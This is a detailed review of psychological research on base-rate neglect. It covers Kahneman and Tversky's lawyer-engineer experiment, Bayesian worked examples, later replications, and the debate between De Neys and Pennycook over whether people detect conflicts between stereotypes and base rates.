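# Base-rate neglect: how well it replicates, who shows it, and whether people notice

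## The lawyer and engineer experiment and how well it has held up

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge what a person or thing is by how well a description fits, while giving too little weight to how common each possibility is. A possibility's base rate is its share of the group the case comes from. In a room of 70 lawyers and 30 engineers, the base rate of engineers is 30%. Someone who hears that one person in the room enjoys mathematical puzzles, and concludes that the person is an engineer without considering the 70 lawyers, has neglected the base rate. Psychologists have studied the tendency since the early 1970s, mostly with short written problems, and still disagree about how strong it is and who shows it.

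Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, reported the experiment that much of the later work copies or disputes. They told 85 paid volunteers at the University of Oregon that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and had written a short description of each. Another 86 volunteers read the same story with the numbers swapped. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability of each person's profession. One description was of Jack, a careful and conservative father of four with no interest in politics, whose hobbies included carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Finally, both groups made the same estimate for a person with no description.

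When people had no description, they gave the base rate, 30% in one group and 70% in the other. When they had a description, the base rate had little effect on their answers. The average probability of "engineer" was 50% in the group with 30 engineers and 55% in the group with 70. The clearest example was Dick, a married man of 30, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky had written this description to carry no information about his profession, so the right answer was again the base rate, but the median estimate was 50% in both groups.

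Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable it is that Jack is an engineer by how closely he resembles their picture of one. Another experiment in the same paper supported this explanation. They gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, self-centred student with little sympathy for others, and asked them to rank nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. The rankings correlated .97 with another group's judgments of how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field, and −.65 with estimates of how many students each field had. More than 95% thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the estimates put about three times as many students in humanities and education as in computer science.

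### Bayes' rule and when the stereotype answer is correct

Bayes' rule states how to combine a base rate with a description. Its simplest form uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that the person is an engineer come from the base rate, and are 30 to 70 in the first group and 70 to 30 in the second. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the description is if the person is an engineer than if the person is a lawyer. The posterior odds are the odds after taking both into account.

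Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for Jack's description, but the test doesn't require it. Both groups read the same description, so the ratio cancels when you divide one group's odds by the other's, leaving (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. However strongly people think the description suggests an engineer, raising the share of engineers from 30% to 70% should multiply their odds that Jack is one by about 5.4.

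A person in the first group who answers 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, is implicitly using a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or 2.33. If told there were 70 engineers, the same person should give odds of 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84%. The average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the group told there were 70 engineers.

The same arithmetic shows that choosing the stereotype is often right. With 70 lawyers and 30 engineers, "engineer" is the more probable answer when the likelihood ratio exceeds 2.33. If 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers fit a description, the ratio is 3, so the person is more probably an engineer. With 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, the ratio must exceed 199. Even if 80% of engineers fitted the description, "lawyer" would be the better answer if more than about four lawyers in a thousand also fitted it.

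| Likelihood ratio | Engineer, if 30 engineers and 70 lawyers | Engineer, if 70 engineers and 30 lawyers | Engineer, if 5 engineers and 995 lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Dick) | 30% | 70% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 56% | 88% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 81% | 96% | 4.8% |
| 200 | 99% | 99.8% | 50.1% |

Psychologists call it a conflict problem when the stereotype and the base rate point to different answers, and a no-conflict problem when they agree. In a conflict problem with a 70 to 30 split, a person who picks the answer that fits the stereotype may have weighed all the evidence correctly. That is much harder to argue at 995 to 5, which is one reason experiments on whether people notice the conflict favour such extreme splits.

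### The standard explanation

The error is usually explained in terms of two kinds of thinking. Type 1 thinking is fast and uses little working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 thinking is slower and depends on working memory. Pennycook, Trippas and colleagues (2014) summarised the common view in *Base Rates* before testing it. On this view, people can use the description with Type 1 thinking alone but need Type 2 thinking to use base rates, so the stereotype comes to mind first and many people answer without thinking further.

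Some evidence fits this account. In *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use*, a study of 438 students at two American state universities, Obrecht and Chesney (2016) found that students used base rates more when prompted to deliberate. But the finding does not settle when the base rate enters a person's mind. One hypothesis they tested was that people have some intuitive access to base rates and need deliberation only to make full use of them.

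The two-response procedure can separate these possibilities. People give a first answer at once, often under a deadline or while remembering something unrelated, and then a second answer with time to think. If the standard account is right, base-rate answers should be rare at first and appear mainly as corrections.

### Repeating the experiment

"Base-rate neglect" can refer to a strong claim, that people ignore base rates, or a weak one, that they underweight them. Swapping the base rates should leave people's answers unchanged under the strong claim, and shift them by less than Bayes' rule requires under the weak one. The 1973 result was already evidence against the strong claim in its strictest form, since the five-point difference was small but statistically significant. Kahneman and Tversky themselves wrote that people "largely ignored" the base rates.

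Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, repeated the procedure with 48 students at the University of Constance in Germany. They kept Jack and Dick and added four descriptions of real engineers and lawyers, which those people's friends had supplied. Swapping the base rates moved the average answer by 9.8 points, about twice the original effect but still well short of the shift Bayes' rule requires. On a scale where 0 is complete neglect and 1 is full Bayesian use, the students scored .35.

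Gigerenzer and his co-authors attributed the larger effect to their less stereotyped descriptions, and the same reasoning applies to the original result. If a description fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, Bayes' rule gives a 99% chance that the person is an engineer when the group has 70 engineers and 93% when it has 30, a gap of under six points. If the description fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, the gap should be 37 points. A small average effect is therefore weak evidence of neglect when the descriptions are extreme. Extreme descriptions don't fully explain the 1973 result, though, because Kahneman and Tversky compared each description with the Bayesian prediction separately, and the answers for all five were closer to complete neglect. Dick is the hardest of the five to explain this way, since his description gives no information and the gap should therefore be the full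 40 points.

The results of later experiments differ most for Dick. The Constance students repeated the original result almost exactly, with averages of 60% and 61%. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, Wells and Harvey found 36% and 54% in 1978. Ginosar and Trope found an even wider gap in 1980. The number of descriptions each person read may explain the difference. Ginosar and Trope gave each person one, whereas Kahneman and Tversky gave five, and a reader who has just matched Jack to a stereotype may keep matching when they reach Dick. In the Constance data, people who read about Dick first seemed to use the base rate more, but that comparison had only four people in each cell and the effect was not statistically significant.

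A large modern replication of the 1973 experiments is under way, but no final results had appeared by December 2026. Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, prepared it as a Registered Report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan before anyone collects data. A letter from a late round of that review, *Reply to 3rd RNR decision letter reviews #609*, mentions a minimum sample of 800 people. The results in the public draft come from randomly generated data and only show what the finished article will look like. A separate preregistered study of 623 people reproduced eight of nine problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper on representativeness, but those problems are different from the ones in the 1973 experiments.

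### How much weight people give to base rates

By the 1990s the strong claim that people routinely ignore base rates had lost support. Jonathan Koehler's 1996 review argued that the experiments, including the lawyer and engineer problem, do not support it. Koehler also questioned the standard used to judge answers correct. A laboratory problem supplies the base rate, while in ordinary life people must first decide which group a case belongs to. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, thought the review attempted a balanced view but did not distinguish clearly enough between situations in which a person must adopt the base rate as a probability and those in which a person merely may.

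A related difficulty arises in the laboratory, where experimenters usually assume that people believe the base rate they are given. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (2022) points out that a person who doubts the figure, or remembers it only vaguely, can look like someone who neglects it.

The missing likelihood ratio is an easier problem to fix. For *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (2023), Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti asked 80 students in Lisbon to supply it. Before each problem, a student estimated what percentage of engineers and what percentage of lawyers would fit the description. The researchers then used those estimates to choose base rates that made the correct answer 25%, 50% or 75%. For example, a student who thought that 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers would fit was told that the group had 10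 engineers and 90 lawyers, which made the correct answer a 25% chance that the person was an engineer.

The median answers were 25%, 50% and 60%, so the typical student was exactly right at two of the three levels. Average answers were too high where the correct figure was 25% and too low where it was 75%, which Ferreira and colleagues took as evidence that students underweighted the base rate. That is plausible, but people who avoid the ends of a scale would produce much the same pattern. The task also reminded students of their own percentages just before they answered, which probably made it easier to combine the two sources than in 1973. Ferreira and colleagues also surveyed earlier work and similarly concluded that people rarely ignore base rates completely but usually give them too little weight.

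People underweight base rates on average, however, but this describes most individuals poorly. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, noted that almost all the evidence came from problems with very low base rates and very accurate evidence, such as a good medical test for a rare disease. They tested a much wider range of values and modelled each participant separately. Neglect appeared across the wider range too, but the participants fell into two clusters, one that almost entirely ignored the base rate and one that almost entirely accounted for it. A Bayesian model best described the second cluster. The first fitted a model in which people add up the pieces of information with fixed weights instead of multiplying odds.

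Participants also split when problems ask for a choice instead of a percentage. In *When Type 2 Processing Misfires*, they gave the base-rate answer on 97% of no-conflict problems and 46% of conflict problems. They also gave it on 26% of problems where the base rate was not valid evidence. Those who relied on base rates most in the ordinary conflict problems tended to do so in the invalid ones too, so a base-rate answer does not prove good statistical reasoning.

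### Sampling, causes and context

Base rates matter in the lawyer and engineer problem only if the description was really drawn at random. In 1973 the experimenters wrote the descriptions themselves, so a volunteer who noticed how neatly Jack fitted the stereotype had some reason to doubt the draw. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore had another 49 students draw the descriptions. Each student watched the experimenter fold ten sheets of paper, three marked E for engineer and seven marked L for lawyer, or the reverse, and drop them into an empty urn. The student then drew one and judged the description on it. The students could not see that every sheet in an urn carried the same description. The effect of swapping the base rates rose from 9.8 to 17.3 points, and the score for base-rate use rose from .35 to .63. For Dick's description, the effect rose from about one point to nearly 18.

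In their second experiment, students estimated the chance that a German football team had won a match, given how many of its 34 games it won that season and the score at half-time. The season's record is the base rate, and the half-time score corresponds to the description. Among 48 students who judged matches with several different base rates, none ignored the base rate, and the median answers followed Bayes' rule closely if a one-goal lead is assumed to have a likelihood ratio of 2. The researchers derived that figure from the students' answers, which makes the close fit less surprising. In a real season the ratio was about 3, so the students gave the half-time score too little weight, which is the opposite of the error in the 1973 experiment.

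Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, found that the same people gave the base rate too much weight in problems about coloured balls from urns and too little in versions of the cab problem. In the cab problem, 85% of a city's taxis are green, 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time reports a blue taxi at an accident. The correct probability that the taxi was blue is 41%. The data came from 48 participants who worked through 12 problems at Constance in 1988. Both kinds of problem had the same structure and range of numbers. Wording the problems as frequencies, which many researchers had expected to help, made no difference to either bias. *How People Use Statistics* (2023) suggests that people attend to whatever is salient in a problem and neglect the rest, even when it is relevant, which would explain such instability.

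People's beliefs about how jobs are assigned also affect their answers. Two online experiments from 2020, with 799 participants in total, used conflict problems with splits such as 995 to 5 and asked some people to imagine an unfamiliar society. In one version, the government assigned jobs by personality test; in another, it assigned them at random. People gave more base-rate answers when jobs were random than when personality decided them, while the imagined society made no difference on no-conflict problems. This is good evidence of flexibility but weaker evidence about neglect, because the story changes the correct answer. If jobs are random, a personality description has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the answer depends only on the base rate. In the second experiment, neither story reliably changed people's answers compared with having no story.

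Adler and Dewitt (2024), in *Re-Examining Base-Rate Neglect*, moved further from the laboratory problem. They asked 2,052 British adults to imagine dating Sam, who had cheated on one of three former partners, and to rate their confidence that Sam would be faithful. The one-in-three record stayed the same, but the circumstances of the cheating varied. Average confidence was 51.5 out of 100 when Sam had cheated in the oldest relationship and 47.1 when it was the latest. It was also higher when Sam had cheated with one person than with several. Contrary to the prediction, people trusted Sam slightly more when the former partner revealed the affair than when Sam confessed.

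Only 3.8% of participants explicitly mentioned the one-in-three figure when they explained their rating, but the coding was strict. Counting any mention of the cheating would have included almost everyone. Adler and Dewitt take the explanations as a sign of sophisticated reasoning about the base rate. The explanations do show people asking what a past record means before relying on it. But the record never varied, so the experiment cannot measure how much weight anyone gave it, and there is no correct answer for Sam to score the ratings against.

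## De Neys's experiments on whether people notice the conflict

A person who answers "engineer" when 995 of 1,000 people are lawyers may not have considered the numbers, or may have considered them and followed the description anyway. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, and psychologists disagreed about which was typical. Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Evans thought people monitor their intuitions loosely and usually miss the conflict with the base rate. Seymour Epstein and Steven Sloman thought people notice the conflict but often can't resist the intuition.

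De Neys and Glumicic (2008), in *Conflict monitoring in dual process theories of thinking*, tried to settle whether people notice the conflict by recording what they did while working on a problem, as well as their answers. The problems followed the lawyer and engineer format but used splits such as 995 to 5. A typical problem of this kind is about Jo, who is 23, has almost completed an engineering degree and spends Friday nights out with friends, beer and loud music. People have to judge whether Jo is more likely to be a man or a woman.

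| | Conflict version | No-conflict version |
|---|---|---|
| Group that Jo comes from | 995 women, 5 men | 5 women, 995 men |
| Answer that fits the description | Man | Man |
| Answer that fits the base rate | Woman | Man |

Both versions use the same description, so someone who ignores the base rates altogether should treat them identically.

### Speech, answer times, rereading and memory

De Neys and Glumicic first asked people to think aloud. Participants hardly ever mentioned the group sizes, apart from the few who gave the base-rate answer. They didn't say, for example, that Jo was probably a man even though there were far more women. On its own, this result supports Kahneman and Evans.

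The other measures supported Epstein and Sloman. People took longer over conflict problems than over no-conflict problems, even when they gave the stereotype answer. In one version of the task, people had to hold down a button to see the base rates, and they looked at them more on conflict problems. De Neys and Glumicic also gave a surprise memory test. People remembered the group sizes better for conflict problems, even those who had given the stereotype answer every time.

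De Neys and Glumicic concluded that people detect the conflict without being able to put it into words. Someone can sense that an answer is a little off but be unable to name the principle it breaks, so people who don't mention the base rates aren't necessarily unaware of them. The extra time, rereading and memory show that the numbers affected people who never mentioned them. But De Neys and Glumicic also described detection as nearly flawless, which is harder to establish from averages, because a difference between two averages can come from only some people on some problems.

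### Memory load, confidence and brain activity

In *The effortless nature of conflict detection during thinking*, Franssens and De Neys (2009) tested whether noticing the conflict takes effort. Seventy-four psychology students at the University of Leuven in Belgium each answered 12 problems. Four were conflict problems, four were no-conflict problems, and four were neutral problems, in which the description fitted both groups about equally well. About half the students also had to remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid while they answered.

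The memory load reduced base-rate answers on conflict and neutral problems and had no effect on no-conflict problems, as the standard account predicts. It did not weaken students' memory for the base rates of conflict problems, which they still recalled better than those of no-conflict problems. They also did not protect their memory by slowing down on conflict problems in particular. Their average time on a conflict problem was 16.5 seconds without the load and 17.4 with it, compared with 13.8 and 15.2 on a no-conflict problem. Franssens and De Neys concluded that detecting the conflict takes much less effort than resolving it, but they did not call detection fully automatic. That caution is reasonable, because the load's effect on the answers was modest (p = .04), and a heavier load might have disrupted detection too.

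These reactions could still be a by-product, with some part of the brain registering the clash without affecting the person's judgment. To test this, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, asked 247 Leuven undergraduates to rate their confidence from 0% to 100% after each of six problems. The students gave the base-rate answer on 20% of conflict problems and 95% of no-conflict problems. Their confidence was about 10% lower on the conflict problems, and the drop was just as large when the researchers looked only at stereotype answers.

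Students might have learned what the experiment was about during it, so De Neys and colleagues also compared only the first problem each student saw. Those who gave the stereotype answer to a conflict problem were still less confident than those who began with a no-conflict problem. A further experiment tested 235 adolescents and also included a second type of probability problem. Confidence fell by 4% among those aged about 13 and by 10% among those aged about 16. De Neys and colleagues had predicted this difference because the general ability to monitor conflict develops late. On the first base-rate problem alone, the younger group showed no drop, but those comparisons involved fewer than 30 people per group.

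Brain measurements gave similar results. In a 2008 imaging study by De Neys, Vartanian and Goel, the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with detecting conflict, was more active on conflict problems whichever answer people gave. A region they associate with suppressing responses was active only when people gave the base-rate answer. *Fast and slow thinking*, by Bago, Frey and colleagues, used EEG, which records the timing of the brain's electrical activity precisely, and found that sensitivity to the conflict appeared early.

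### Logical intuition

These results were hard to explain on the standard account, in which the base-rate answer comes from Type 2 thinking. People can notice a conflict only if both answers are in some way available to them, yet those who gave the stereotype answer had supposedly done little or no Type 2 thinking. Sloman's solution was that Type 1 and Type 2 thinking start together on every problem. Detection would then depend on demanding mental work, which is hard to reconcile with people detecting the conflict under a memory load.

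De Neys proposed instead that Type 1 thinking produces both answers. Reading "995 women and 5 men" quickly brings a woman to mind, just as a description mentioning engineering and beer brings a man to mind. De Neys calls the intuition based on the numbers a logical intuition, a fast, effortless sense of the answer that logic or probability supports. People usually give the answer with the stronger intuition behind it, and they feel more doubt when the two are close in strength. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) later argued more generally that deliberation is not the only source of correct answers.

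If people have logical intuitions, some of them should give the base-rate answer straight away. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tested this in four experiments with 419 adults, using the two-response procedure. Each problem named two groups, gave a one-word description such as "strong", and then showed the base rates together with the question. In the first experiment, people were told to give the first answer that came to mind. The second added a three-second limit, the third a memory load, and the fourth both. Bago and De Neys chose three seconds because a separate group took 2.9 seconds on average just to read a problem and click.

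| First answer | Final answer | Share of conflict problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | Stereotype | 56.7% |
| Base rate | Base rate | 30.0% |
| Stereotype | Base rate | 10.1% |
| Base rate | Stereotype | 3.2% |

People ended with the base-rate answer on about 40% of conflict problems, and in 74.8% of those cases they had already given it as their first response. The time limit and the load did not make these immediate base-rate answers less common. Guessing doesn't explain them, since people gave the right answer both first and last on about 90% of no-conflict problems.

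People's confidence in their first answer also fitted De Neys's proposal. It was lower than on no-conflict problems, by about 6 points when they kept a stereotype answer, 7 points when they kept a base-rate answer, and 21 points when they later abandoned a base-rate answer. People seemed drawn to both answers, most strongly when they were about to change their minds.

This is good evidence against the idea that people reach base-rate answers mainly by correcting an initial answer. However, the format may have encouraged base-rate answers. The base rates came last, right beside the question, and Obrecht and Chesney cite earlier work in which people gave base rates more weight when they came after the description. In the 1973 experiment, people read the base rates first.

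### What deliberation and training add

Deliberation still helped in Bago and De Neys's experiments, where people corrected a first answer on one conflict problem in ten. Its effect was also limited in Obrecht and Chesney's study. One problem described Paul, a well-spoken man from a wealthy suburb, drawn from a group of 997 nurses and 3 doctors. Before judging Paul's profession, some students rated the strength of an argument that he was probably a nurse because nearly everyone in the group was. On a scale from 1 (very confident in the stereotype answer) to 6 (very confident in the base-rate answer), rating such arguments raised the average judgment from 2.57 to 2.91, which is still on the stereotype side.

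Rating an argument for the stereotype also moved students towards the base rate, from 2.61 to 2.86. Stopping to think therefore seems to have mattered more than being reminded of the numbers. Some versions of the arguments explained why the information was relevant, but this had no detectable effect on the judgments.

Direct teaching had a much larger effect. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, gave 101 people three conflict problems to practise on. After each one, 50 of them read a short explanation of the correct answer. One explanation was that firemen may be braver than businessmen in general, but a brave person from a group of 996 businessmen and 4 firemen is still probably a businessman. The other 51 practised without explanations. Before and after the practice, everyone solved conflict problems with the two-response procedure, giving the first answer under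 a time limit and a memory load.

Among people who read the explanations, base-rate answers rose from 27% to 75% at the first response and from 54% to 86% at the second. Among those who didn't, they rose from 40% to 46% and from 60% to 70%. Most of the trained group's improvement came from people getting the answer right immediately, and a retest showed that the effect lasted at least two months. But training gave no extra benefit on neutral base-rate problems or other kinds of reasoning puzzles. Boissin and colleagues' results show that people can learn to give the base-rate answer quickly, but not that most untrained people already have the intuition.

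### Do people know that their answer is doubtful?

Slower, less confident answers show that people are sensitive to the numbers, but not necessarily that they suspect a mistake. De Neys and colleagues considered a rival explanation, which they called the weighing view, that people consider the base rate, find it less convincing than the description, and choose the stereotype answer without trying to resist it.

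Bayes' rule shows why such a person would be less confident. Suppose someone believes that Jo's description is 400 times more probable for a man than for a woman. If the group has 5 men and 995 women, the odds that Jo is a man are 400 × 5/995, or about 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If it has 995 men and 5 women, the probability is above 99.99%. This person should answer "man" both times but be much less sure in the first case. A ratio of 400 is far too high for a liking for beer and loud music, so the person is wrong about the description, but the drop in confidence doesn't show that they have noticed this error.

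De Neys and colleagues replied that the weighing view also implies their main claim, that the base rate has some influence on people's judgment. They also cited an experiment by De Neys and Franssens as evidence of a struggle. After conflict problems, people were slower to recognise words associated with the stereotype, as if they had been trying to suppress it. The effect was smaller but still present when people had given the stereotype answer.

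The ratings Obrecht and Chesney collected fit the weighing view better. Students who leaned towards the stereotype answer on conflict problems rated the argument for the stereotype as stronger than the argument for the base rate, even though they had just read a clear case for the base rate.

Newman (2017), in *Explicitly Aware of Conflict*, went further and argued that people are consciously aware of the conflict and choose how to resolve it. In the first of two experiments, 120 people estimated probabilities for conflict, no-conflict and neutral problems while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Afterwards they reported fairly high awareness of the conflict. Of the 120, 53 said they had relied mostly on the descriptions, 26 said mostly on the numbers, and 41 said they had decided case by case. Their estimates matched these accounts, and those who said they relied on the numbers gave estimates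 closest to the base rates.

People can therefore describe their approach better than the thinking-aloud results suggested. But asking people about conflict after the task may prompt them to say they noticed one. Reported awareness was also unrelated to confidence, answer times or gaze, although Newman had predicted a relationship.

Newman's confidence ratings are a more serious challenge to De Neys's interpretation:

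| Base rates | Conflict | No-conflict | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 995 to 5 | 6.62 | 7.28 | 6.32 |
| 700 to 300 | 6.62 | 6.91 | 6.10 |
| 510 to 490 | 6.74 | 6.82 | 6.16 |

If conflict makes people doubt their answers, their confidence on conflict problems should fall as the base rates become more extreme. It barely changed, while confidence on no-conflict problems rose, which suggests that people feel surer when the description and the base rates agree. People were also slowest and least confident on neutral problems, which contain no conflict. Franssens and De Neys's students also took as long over neutral problems as over conflict problems when they had no memory load. Slowness and low confidence are therefore not specific signs of conflict.

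However, Newman's participants gave percentages, and people may feel more comfortable with a compromise figure than with a forced choice between "man" and "woman". The ratings also don't undermine the basic finding, because agreement between the description and the base rate can reassure people only if they have taken in the base rate.

Sensitivity to the conflict may also vary from person to person. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, people who improved after training had been less confident on conflict problems before it, while those who kept giving stereotype answers had not. This comparison is weak evidence because only about six people failed to improve. The measure is also noisy in small samples. Before any training, confidence at the first response was 13.3 points lower on conflict problems in one randomly assigned group and 0.6 points higher in the other.

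Researchers also dispute whether the intuitions are really logical. Ghasemi and colleagues argued in 2022 that they may come from surface features that happen to coincide with the right answer. Their experiments used logical arguments, but the objection applies easily to base rates. Given 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, a person who picks the bigger number will give the base-rate answer without understanding probability. This habit would also explain why some people in *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* gave base-rate answers even when the base rate was not valid evidence.

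Bago and De Neys call an answer "logical" if standard logic or probability theory counts it as correct, however the person reached it. An answer can therefore be logical in their sense even if the person was only reacting to the bigger number. But De Neys and colleagues had also argued that lower confidence shows that people implicitly accept the rules of probability. That stronger conclusion doesn't follow if people are only reacting in this way.

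Feiman, in *Conflict paradigms cannot reveal competence*, questions whether conflict problems can show if people are able to use base rates. Feiman agrees with De Neys that correct answers need not come from deliberation, but compares these experiments to studying how people walk by chaining weights to their ankles. Someone who falls over may walk well without the weights, and someone who gives the stereotype answer about Jo may be able to use a base rate when no stereotype interferes. Neutral problems come closer to testing that ability, and most people solve them easily when they have time to think.

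## Pennycook's experiments with milder base rates and quick answers

Most of De Neys's evidence that people notice the conflict came from splits such as 995 to 5, which are hard to miss. The original lawyer and engineer problem used 70 to 30. If people notice only extreme conflicts, they may still overlook most of the conflicts they meet in ordinary life.

Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2012), in *Are we good at detecting conflict during reasoning?*, tested this in five experiments with 208 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In Experiments 1 to 3, students read five of a person's personality traits and judged which of two university subjects that person was studying. Students in Experiment 1 saw no numbers, so they had to rely on their own idea of how many people took each subject. Students in Experiment 2 saw the average estimates from Experiment 1, which were about 70%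 and 30%, and those in Experiment 3 saw splits such as 995 to 5. Experiments 4 and 5 used De Neys and Glumicic's problems.

| Experiment | Base rates | Base-rate answers on conflict problems | Time on no-conflict problems | Time for stereotype answers on conflict problems | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (subjects) | Not stated | 21% | 11.5 s | 11.5 s | 0.0 s |
| 2 (subjects) | About 70 to 30 | 39% | 13.9 s | 14.6 s | 0.7 s |
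| 3 (subjects) | About 995 to 5 | 59% | 11.5 s | 13.7 s | 2.2 s |
| 4 (De Neys and Glumicic's problems) | About 995 to 5 | 24% | 17.4 s | 19.7 s | 2.3 s |
| 5 (De Neys and Glumicic's problems) | About 70 to 30 | 26% | 16.0 s | 16.5 s | 0.5 s |

Students who gave the stereotype answer slowed down by more than two seconds when the base rates were extreme. When the base rates were milder, the extra time was 0.7 seconds or less and not statistically significant. Complete neglect can't explain the lack of a significant slowdown, because the students in Experiment 2 gave the base-rate answer about twice as often as De Neys and Glumicic's participants had. Pennycook and colleagues concluded that people do not reliably detect the conflict unless the base rates are extreme. Because De Neys and Franssens had found signs of detection at 90 to 10, Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold somewhere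 between 70% and 90%.

The contrast is less firm than it looks in the table. Comparing the extra time across all five experiments gave p = .032 with raw times, but p = .087 after a transformation that reduces the influence of very slow answers. The times also included reading the whole problem, which could easily hide an effect of half a second. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledged that they used only one measure, and that confidence, memory or brain activity might reveal detection that answer times miss.

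### Base rates in quick answers

Two other sets of experiments gave the standard account a different problem, because they suggested that base rates can affect people's judgments almost immediately.

In 2012 Pennycook and Valerie Thompson gave 62 volunteers in Saskatchewan 18 problems in De Neys and Glumicic's format. Of these volunteers, 32 saw base rates such as 995 nurses and 5 doctors, while the other 30 read the same problems without the numbers. Everyone estimated probabilities with the two-response procedure, and the text changed colour after 12 seconds to hurry the first answer.

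The base rates changed people's first estimates on every type of problem, yet the people who saw them took no longer to give those estimates. This is hard to explain if using a base rate takes slow, additional thinking. More time did not reliably help either. On conflict problems, people moved towards the base rate about 30% of the time and away from it about 23% of the time, and the average estimate shifted slightly towards the stereotype.

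People also rarely gave intermediate estimates on conflict problems. On a scale where 100 means full agreement with the larger group, most first estimates were above 90 or below 10. The average suggests moderate underweighting of base rates, but few individual answers showed it. Stengard and colleagues later found a similar split between participants, but in Pennycook's data 75% of people gave at least one high and one low estimate, so many switched strategy from one problem to the next.

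Twelve seconds is long enough that some people may have deliberated before giving their "first" answer. Pennycook, Trippas and colleagues (2014) used a test that depends less on catching the first thought. They told people to answer some problems according to "beliefs" and others according to "statistics". If the stereotype comes to mind quickly and the base rate only after effort, the stereotype should interfere when people try to use statistics, but the base rate should come to mind too late to interfere when they answer from belief.

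Instead, the two sources interfered with each other about equally. When they conflicted, people were slower and less confident under both instructions, and the interference remained when they had to answer within a time limit. The instructions may have contributed to the interference, since asking people to use one source can draw their attention to the other. The result is still good evidence that people can take in an extreme base rate quickly, even when they have no use for it.

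### The rapid-response task and the three-stage model

Small delays are hard to measure with a problem that takes 15 seconds to read, so Pennycook and his colleagues developed the rapid-response task, which replaces the long description with a single word. People first see the two groups, such as nannies and politicians, then a trait such as "kind", and finally the base rates and the question. To choose the traits, the researchers asked 86 students which words best described a typical member of various groups. Eighteen chose "kind" for nannies and one chose it for politicians. The final set had 132 items, and people typically answered within a second or two.

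In *What makes us think?*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) used this task to test a three-stage model of when people start to think harder. Suppose the group has 995 politicians and 5 nannies, and the person is kind.

1. **Competing first answers.** "Kind" brings a nanny to mind and the numbers bring a politician to mind. Both answers come from Type 1 thinking, but the stereotype usually arrives first.
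2. **Detection or failure.** People may notice that the answers clash. If they don't, because the second answer came too late or never came at all, they accept the first with little further thought.
3. **Rationalization or override.** People who notice the clash start Type 2 thinking. They may look for reasons to keep "nanny", which is rationalization, or suppress it and choose "politician", which is override. Pennycook and colleagues call override "cognitive decoupling".

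The model includes De Neys's idea of competing intuitions, but in it people can fail to notice that the intuitions conflict. They can also think hard and still give the stereotype answer.

Stage 1 predicts that base rates will influence quick answers. The 2015 experiments did not test this, so the evidence comes from the earlier experiments and from the immediate base-rate answers that Bago and De Neys later recorded. Stage 2 predicts that most people will slow down before giving a stereotype answer to a conflict problem, but some will not, particularly when the base rates are moderate. Stage 3 predicts that rationalization and override are separate processes, so a change to the problem could lengthen only one of them.

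In Experiment 1, 62 students answered problems with extreme base rates. They took about 0.7 seconds on no-conflict problems, 1.1 seconds to give a stereotype answer to a conflict problem, and 1.3 seconds to give a base-rate answer. But 10 of the 58 students in this analysis were no slower to give stereotype answers to conflict problems than to answer no-conflict problems. These 10 gave the base-rate answer on only 5.8% of conflict problems, compared with 48.7% for the other students. They also picked the plainly wrong answer on 5.4% of no-conflict problems, so their few base-rate answers may have been slips.

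Experiment 2 randomly assigned 60 students to moderate or extreme base rates:

| | Moderate (about 700 to 300) | Extreme (about 995 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate answers on conflict problems | 28% | 49% |
| Extra time before stereotype answers | 120 ms | 598 ms |
| Extra time before base-rate answers | 692 ms | 717 ms |
| Students with no slowdown before stereotype answers | 8 of 28 | 5 of 28 |

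The extra time before stereotype answers was much shorter with moderate base rates, while the extra time before base-rate answers hardly changed. This fits the prediction that the two delays have different causes. The shorter delay, 120 ms, was still statistically significant, so the students showed some detection at about 70 to 30. Pennycook and colleagues had found no reliable sign of it in 2012, and they suggested that the new task might be more sensitive or benefit from many more items.

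The order of the problems also mattered. In Experiment 3, students saw moderate and extreme base rates in separate blocks. Those who began with moderate base rates slowed by 86 ms on the moderate conflict problems and 574 ms on the extreme ones. Those who began with extreme base rates slowed by 121 ms and 197 ms, and the difference between these two figures was not statistically significant. Pennycook and colleagues thought that seeing extreme base rates first helped students notice the moderate conflicts, but a rise from 86 to 121 ms is slight. The larger change was in the extreme problems, which seem to have stood out more when they came after milder ones.

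Experiment 4 varied whether the base rates came before or after the trait. Putting them first reduced base-rate answers from 46% to 18% with moderate base rates and from 58% to 37% with extreme ones. This strengthens the doubt about Bago and De Neys's experiments, which also put the base rates last. Putting the base rates first also tended to make stereotype answers faster and base-rate answers slower. This pattern was statistically significant overall, but most of the separate comparisons were not.

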